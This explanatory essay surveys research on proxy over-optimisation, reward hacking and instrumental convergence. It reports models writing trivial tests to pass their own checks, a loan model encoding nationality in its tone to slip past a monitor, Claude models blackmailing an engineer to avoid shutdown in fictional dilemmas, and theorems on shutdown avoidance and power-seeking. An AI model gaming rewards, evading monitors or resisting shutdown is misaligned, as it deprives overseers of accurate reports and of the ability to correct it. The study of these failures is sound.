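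The damage here is modest. The final state is worse than the best one (5 and 5, worth 4.47) but still better than the start, because quality can't fall below zero, where it adds nothing. If the true value uses natural logarithms instead of square roots, very low quality does unlimited harm. The true value then rises from 1.39 at the start to 2.77 at (8, 2), drops to about zero at (9.9, 0.1) and −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01), and keeps falling. The AI and its proxy are the same in both versions, so how bad the outcome gets depends on how much harm people suffer when they lose what the proxy leaves out.

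### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and the proxy mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- People's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
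- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The AI pushes the proxy all the way to its highest feasible value, or upwards without end.
- For every utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low. This holds for every such proxy and every route the AI might take. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the result fails for some proxy.

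Suppose the AI has settled on a state in which some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, and score higher. So the state that scores best on the proxy must have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The proxy included only revenue and engagement quality. As the recommender optimised this proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened when the proxy was any other pair of attributes.

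The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the delivery owner's value were simply speed plus quality, it would be 10 at both (8, 2) and (10, 0), so over-optimising would do no harm. Diminishing returns rule that case out, and they are common enough that the exception offers little reassurance. A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only attributes the proxy leaves out completely, which can be far worse than undervaluing them. In the logarithmic version, if the proxy gives quality a tenth of its proper weight, the AI stops at roughly (9.1, 0.9). The true value there is 2.11, well short of the best possible 3.22 but better than the start.

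The same paper helps explain why weak optimisation often goes well. If the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the current margin, and the AI doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy raise true utility. People can exploit this by changing the proxy as they go. The delivery owner could have the AI raise speed to 5, then switch the proxy to quality and reach the best split. But the AI must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it mustn't hinder the switch. These conditions would be harder to meet with AIs that act faster and are more able to resist changes to their proxy.

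### Over-optimised reward models

In practice, much of the proxy is a trained model. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training against the reward model continues.

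Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimised language models against each proxy using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They then checked the results against the gold model.

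They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how far the distribution of a model's answers has moved from the original one. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early benefit of optimising and $\beta$ is the rate at which errors in the proxy eat into it. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold scores.

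Simple noise in the proxy can't easily explain a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A strong search will favour answers whose errors happen to raise their proxy scores, so an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only 2 points above average in true quality. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Because the gold score fell, either the errors were distributed differently or the search had reached answers that the proxy systematically misjudged.

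Greater capability may not by itself make a mistaken goal more harmful. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. More optimisation did harm, but the larger model didn't do more harm than the smaller one for the same amount of optimisation. A more capable AI would do worse only if it searched harder or reached options that a less capable one can't. This isn't strong evidence either way, because the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

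The rise and fall has held up better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 study as its closest empirical predecessor and notes that the earlier study found no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

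### Sudden falls in true reward

A gradual decline in the true reward would give developers some warning, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found declines with very little warning. They tested nine faulty proxies for the true reward across four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid). For each proxy, they trained networks of increasing size, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

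One of the four involves cars joining a highway. The designers want short commutes and gentle driving, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stop their cars on the ramp. This raises average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber the ones waiting, but it also raises average commute time, because the waiting cars are stuck. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no trend that predicted this change.

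Forms of capability other than size also mattered. In the traffic simulation, letting the AI control acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infections had a similar but slight effect.

True reward did not fall in four of the cases. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and so collected more points, which was the true aim, though some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level. Even where true reward did fall, the outcome could be fairly mild. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward also included political cost, but many public-health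 officials might have preferred its policy.

Pan and colleagues picked the proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Their agents also learned one task from scratch and had no broader knowledge of what people want. Language models have that knowledge, but it didn't always prevent the same kind of failure in Çağatan and Zhao's grids.

### Why the length of a plan matters

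Some ways of gaming a reward take several steps, and the first may earn nothing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies these multi-step "reward hacks".

The simplest setting is a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one block into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. Each block in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent uses one block to obstruct the camera's view, it can push both blocks in. Suppose pushing in one block takes 5 steps, while obstructing the camera and pushing in both takes 15. The agent would earn 0.95 points the first way and 1.85 the second. Obstructing the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent has a reason to do it only if it takes later rewards into account.

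The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and gave it an extra score for steps that looked useful for the rest of the task. When this extra score was accurate, an agent that optimised only one step ahead did the job properly. Agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the score was noisy, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all, but at some horizons they still did it without cheating.

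In two other experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted version called MONA, which trains each step only on that step's own reward. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether success at the second step also reinforced the choice made at the first.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all expected the same output. The programs passed these easily and did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on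 the held-back tests. The pattern was consistent over ten runs of each method. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. This makes the setting less natural.)

In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little disposable income they had. Its accuracy rose above what should have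 been possible without nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

These comparisons used the same model and rewards, so they isolate the effect of optimising across steps fairly well, although two steps is a very short plan. Short-sightedness does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and it may reduce performance.

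Long horizons can also magnify a small error in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a large reward for the real goal but also some reward for a useful intermediate state. Reaching the real goal sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the return takes 1,000 steps, for an average of about 0.1 per step. If waiting at the intermediate state gives 5 per step, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will wait there forever, whereas an agent that cared only about its next reward would take the 100.

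### Forbidding one bad plan

Yudkowsky argues that if we forbid a bad plan, the AI may choose the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents this as a foreseeable problem with adding penalties for particular behaviours.

Suppose an AI is designed to produce human happiness, as some early proposals suggested. It rates giving everyone a certain addictive drug at 100, a chemically similar drug at 99, electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres at 98, and improving people's lives in ordinary ways at 60. The developers penalise the first drug. If the AI knows of only that drug and ordinary improvements, it switches to the improvements, and the fix appears to work. A better planner finds the second drug. If the developers penalise that too, it switches to electrical stimulation. Each penalty rules out a plan the developers recognised,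 so the remaining plans are increasingly ones they didn't think of.

The loan experiment resembles this, since a model penalized for mentioning nationality found a way to convey it without a mention. But the penalty probably wasn't the cause. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model *for* mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training. So the experiment shows that a model can find a method that isn't penalized, but not that penalizing the obvious method made it do so.

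The argument also assumes that the AI still wants what made the forbidden plan attractive. If the developers instead got the AI to care about people's lives going well, the second drug would score badly too, and there would be no bad neighbouring plan to find. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether alignment training blocks particular behaviours or changes the AI's goals.

### Do language models already understand what people mean?

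Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer, described earlier, comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to find a cure as quickly as possible, gives tumours to every living person to run trials. Thorstad thinks this would be a natural mistake for a system that needs its goals as simple formal instructions, but not for one that understands morality and ordinary speech. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the same point in 2023. According to Thorstad, they argue that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

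If this is right, capability helps to solve the problem. A language model told to speed up deliveries would infer that the owner also wants the parcels to arrive intact, so it would account for the attribute that the proxy omitted. Thorstad adds that the size of the error matters. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that achievable amounts of it outweighed everything people could lose. The delivery example partly supports this, since even a small weight on quality prevented the worst outcome.

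An agent can understand a goal without having it, which is the usual reply in the debate over the orthogonality thesis. A prompt's instruction also isn't a language model's final goal. Whatever the model is disposed to pursue came from training, where the proxy is a score rather than a sentence it could interpret charitably. If training rewards a model for passing weak tests it writes itself, knowing what a good test looks like could help it write weak ones.

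The objection does answer the worry that a machine will take instructions too literally. The evidence no longer supports expecting a language model to give people tumours because the prompt left out "and don't hurt anyone". The mistaken goals worth worrying about are the ones that training produces.

### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually direct evidence on this dispute. The researchers placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to advance it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Models that chose blackmail often recognised what they were doing. One described the plan as an ethical grey area that "could be considered blackmail", then decided that its assigned goal mattered more. It understood the ethical problem but lacked the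 right motivation, or at least enough of it.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away in Claude Sonnet 4. Training data is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The rates are averages over three dilemmas: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
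| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 3% |
| The same approach, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice data was by far the most efficient, even though it never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Its effect depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

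Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on separate, broader audits, but training on the advice data did. A model can therefore do well on the test that prompted the training and still behave much as before elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Even its good score overstates how well it behaves, since its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

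Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether models merely learn to recite their constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less, which suggests they had partly absorbed it. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

The reply to Thorstad is correct that understanding isn't enough, but the gap between understanding and motivation doesn't look especially hard to narrow in current models. This is evidence against the view that developers can only restrain a mistaken goal with prohibitions, but it mostly doesn't address faulty rewards. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs. They don't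 believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, the failure that Gao, Pan, Farquhar and their colleagues studied.

Other 2026 results differ on how far alignment training carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character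 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings can be reconciled because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could check whether a method was working. Developers have no such score for shaping a whole character. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. The same examples of good conduct fit more than one goal, as the mazes with few keys did.

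In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The experiments above give some support to holding both views. Poor generalisation does little harm while an AI mostly stays within the situations it trained on. A better planner can look for good outcomes in situations much less like those, where developers have less evidence about which of the compatible goals it learned.

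## Why would agents with different goals seek the same resources?

Developers may be able to predict some of what an AI will do even if they don't know which goal it has learned. Most goals are easier to reach with more time, energy and computing power, so agents with very different final goals may all try to get these resources. Instrumental convergence is philosophers' term for the idea that such agents share instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

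### The chess robot

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro illustrated the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its builders were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

Omohundro's robot differs from an ordinary chess program because it acts in the wider world and can predict what would happen if someone unplugged it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

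Bostrom's 2012 paper gave a similar list of instrumental goals. For the chess robot, the reasons are:

- Survival, because a robot that is off plays no more games.
- An unchanged goal, because a robot that somebody reprograms to play draughts will play less chess.
- Better cognition, because a better search algorithm helps in every later game.
- Better technology, because faster chips let it examine more moves in the same time.
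- More resources, because extra energy and hardware let it play more games, or better ones.

Much the same reasons apply to a robot that wants to prove theorems or make paperclips. Not everyone accepts the whole list. For example, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The reasons are also conditional. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, argues roughly that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, then you should try to get more. The argument doesn't establish how often more resources would help or what an agent would give up to get them.

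### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument into a theorem. Its model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. Each state carries a reward, and the full list of rewards, called the reward function, represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

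The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$ under reward function $R$.

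Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average the optimal value over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts the total over all future steps into a kind of reward per step, so the value stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

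Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move directly to any of nine states, and stay in whichever has the highest reward, has a power of 9/10, the average of the highest of nine draws.

Now suppose an agent must choose between these two positions. One option leads only to shutdown, and the other keeps nine end states open. Each of the ten end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and nine of them lie behind the second option. So avoiding shutdown is the best choice 90% of the time. This figure rests on several assumptions:

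- The rewards of the ten end states are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so nothing makes shutdown better or worse than the others in advance.
- The agent chooses optimally and can reliably reach each of the nine states.
- It remains in its end state forever and cares about its long-run average reward, so what it collects on the way makes no difference.

Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing one distribution. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they needed another way to say what "most" of them favour. They take any reward function and consider all its permutations, meaning all the ways to hand out the same rewards to different states. For example, suppose the end states are shutdown, A and B, and the rewards are 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six, and A or B gets it in the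 other four, so staying on wins the vote by four to two. With ten end states and ten different rewards, it wins by nine to one. "Most reward functions favour staying on" means that staying on never loses such a vote, whatever rewards we start with. (It may tie, so "most" can mean exactly half.)

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller option with one that favours the larger. It requires the larger option to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that if we relabel some states, everything the agent could do under the smaller option matches something it could do under the larger. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller option into one that favours the larger. Each reward function gets a different partner, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger option as favour the smaller.

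The same reasoning applies naturally to shutdown, because an agent that enters that state can't leave it. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

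The theorem is not true just by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions and a detour for the rest.

Power also depends on what an agent knows how to do. Another of the paper's examples has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. If rewards again lie between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows about all five has 5/6. The power of a shutdown state is 1/2 in every case, so on average the random agent loses nothing by being shut down, while the best-informed agent loses the most. This fits the wider argument that more capable agents are more dangerous.

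Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that real agents rarely see the full state of the world or act optimally, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Goals that fit the training

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many ways of making decisions, including ones far from optimal. The main requirement is that the decision-maker is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect what it does.

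But training rules out many goals, so an AI's goal isn't drawn at random from all possible ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether agents still tend to avoid shutdown after training. One of their examples is CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Both goals fit the training levels equally well. Krakovna and Kramar define the "training-compatible goal set" as all reward functions for which the agent's training behaviour is optimal, and they assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set.

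The agent then enters a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or do something else. Their proof has three steps:

1. Training never visited the states in this new situation, so swapping rewards among them produces a goal that fits the training just as well.
2. Suppose the agent's goal favours shutdown. If the agent is patient, shutdown must then have a higher reward than any state it could keep returning to. Swapping those two rewards gives a goal that favours staying on.
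3. If there are $n$ such "recurrent" states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that don't. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside.

With nine recurrent states, that is again 90%. Patience matters because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward many times. For a state three steps away where the agent can then stay, the argument works if $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma) > 1$, which means a discount rate above about 0.62.

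To simplify the problem, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that the world has finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The theorem's result depends heavily on the random draw, which treats everything the agent learned in training as uninformative about the new situation. Even if the agent had accepted shutdown a thousand times in training, the theorem would still give 90% if the next shutdown counted as a new state. Real neural networks carry over at least some of what they learn. For example, training on advice about ethical dilemmas made Claude much less likely to blackmail people, although other alignment training has carried over poorly. So the 90% shouldn't be read as a forecast. A more modest conclusion is that good behaviour in training doesn't logically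 guarantee good behaviour in a new situation, and whether the agent accepts shutdown there depends on how it generalises.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a misaligned goal could persist through training, without assuming that goals are chosen at random. An AI with such a goal might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high reward, and training would strengthen the goal along with the good behaviour. But the AI must first acquire the goal and understand enough about its supervisors to behave this way.

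### Does the count tell us what an AI will do?

One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. If an AI were already doing something terrible, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that resistance is no evidence that it would do something terrible in the first place. Power in the theorem is just the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit people, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad thinks the case for an existential threat needs a much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which says that many agents would pursue goals like power and avoiding shutdown far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

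One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has complete power over the order. But Tarsney finds it plausible that one agent's power comes at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other. This seems to be true of an AI with a mistaken goal and developers who want to correct it.

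Thorstad's second objection is to the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, it does something like counting sheep. If the agent can settle in any of 91 states in Dreamland or nine end states outside it, the best of the 100 is in Dreamland 91% of the time. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown, they will now go and count sheep. If that were true, engineers could easily remove the danger.

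A natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and wouldn't care which one it was in. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but points out that it means giving up the argument based on counting states. If 91 harmless states can matter no more to an agent than one, then we can't infer much from the number of states about whether agents will avoid shutdown.

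This seems right as an objection to the theorem alone. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that an agent cares about how many *relevantly different* things it could bring about. For an agent that wants paperclips, cured patients or profits, all of Dreamland is about as useless as shutdown, while the states outside it differ a great deal. I think this reply is good, but it relies on information about which goals AIs are likely to have, and the count was supposed to work without that information.

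The third objection is that we can't predict how a given agent will act from facts about permuted goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to reassign those four values, and in 18 of them one of the crimes has the highest value. But Thorstad's preference for helping isn't luck, because genes and upbringing don't shape values at random. Likewise, an AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data needn't be lucky to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

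Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that the count leaves out the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't create bad incentives. Tarsney explains that a default tendency could matter even if training can change it, because developers would need to be confident *before* releasing an AI that they had removed the tendency. People have much less experience of how a new and more capable kind of AI turns out than of how children with ordinary upbringings do.

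### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, but finds that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow. Like Thorstad, Gallow objects to inferring that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

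In Gallow's model, the AI's desire for each way the world could go is an independent random draw from a symmetric distribution. If the AI faces a single choice between two options, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever they are. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a data centre as continuing to calculate the digits of pi.

This is consistent with the 90% figure because an AI making a one-off choice has no further decisions to make. Much of the value of survival and resources comes from what an agent can choose to do with them later, so a one-off choice leaves out most of the reason to want them.

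Gallow therefore also considers choices with several options and choices made in sequence, and finds three biases:

- The AI is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages over several random desires, so its expected value tends to be middling. For instance, with normally distributed desires, the value of an act that could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes varies half as much as the value of a certain outcome. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.
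- In many simple decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.
- It is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an AI can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time, so the AI waits on the first day 90% of the time.

The last bias is essentially the one that Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival or power in any ordinary sense. Suppose an AI can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things equal, an AI with random desires is likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. It is also unclear whether removing people would give an AI more choices,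 since other agents tend to force more decisions on it.

Gallow adds that an agent can be *more likely* to do one thing than another without being *likely* to do it. For example, if you ask people for a number between one and a billion, more will say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

The roulette example depends on an unusual kind of desire. The AI may care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself, and these desires are independent of each other. So being alive after the safe option and being alive after one round of roulette are like two unrelated prizes. By contrast, an AI that wants paperclips values them the same however they came about, and it would normally decline the roulette because it can't make paperclips if it dies. Gallow's random desires are much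 less structured than the goals of any AI that people are likely to build. This weakens the roulette example as a guide to real systems, but it equally weakens any argument for danger that begins with random goals.

Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent showing power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow finds that if an AI with random desires has $n$ options, it chooses any given one with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$. With four options that is 12.5%, which is a lot if one of them is seizing control. This lower bound applies only to random desires, so it isn't an estimate for a trained system.

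A separate objection concerns what it means to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of promotion. There are two existing kinds, one based on probability and one on fit, and Sharadin argues that accepting either undermines support for the worrying conclusions.

### Can we rank an agent's options by power?

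Gallow also warns that the claim "power is useful" can become trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful, but so are birthday candles you can have without giving anything up. Tarsney tries to define power so that the claim isn't trivial, with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals than earlier theorems made.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, in which its own choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point, it can bring about certain *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. A wider range of lotteries means more power. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

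- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- The distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions.
- The agent almost certainly cares about something, in that it doesn't rate all outcomes equally.

Suppose one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger option than the smaller one. The agent is almost certain to choose the larger option if that option lets it start from any lottery in the smaller one and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. If the larger option allows such shifts only from the lotteries in a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is only more likely than not to choose it.

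Survival roughly fits the first case. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could produce about the same one by doing nothing. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources fit less neatly. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might expand the range of lotteries open to an agent in every direction, but acknowledges that treating them as useful for literally any end is quite an idealisation.

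Tarsney replies to the objection that these results are trivial by arguing that they also show when agents will make sacrifices for power. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one option gives each a 1/3 chance. A second option lets the agent choose one outcome to have a 40% chance, leaving the others at 30% each. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 0.4 from the second option and about 0.33 from the first. It would accept up to a one-in-six risk of a worthless outcome to get the second option. Most agents would have no reason to take such a risk for free birthday candles.

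The limitation is that most real choices involve trade-offs, where each option offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no score can extend the ranking to these options and predict which of them a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof uses two options, which are easiest to follow with four outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives each of the other three a 1/3 chance. The second lets it boost one outcome to a 1/2 chance and gives each of the others 1/6. Now compare two kinds of agent:

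| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome (utility 0) and values the rest at 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Loves one outcome (utility 1) and values the rest at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent with one hated outcome prefers to eliminate it, while an agent with one loved outcome prefers to boost it. Tarsney's three conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind. A score that ranks eliminating above boosting therefore gives the wrong prediction when most agents have one loved outcome, and the opposite ranking gives the wrong prediction when most have one hated outcome. Ranking the options equally is wrong in both cases, because neither population would split evenly.

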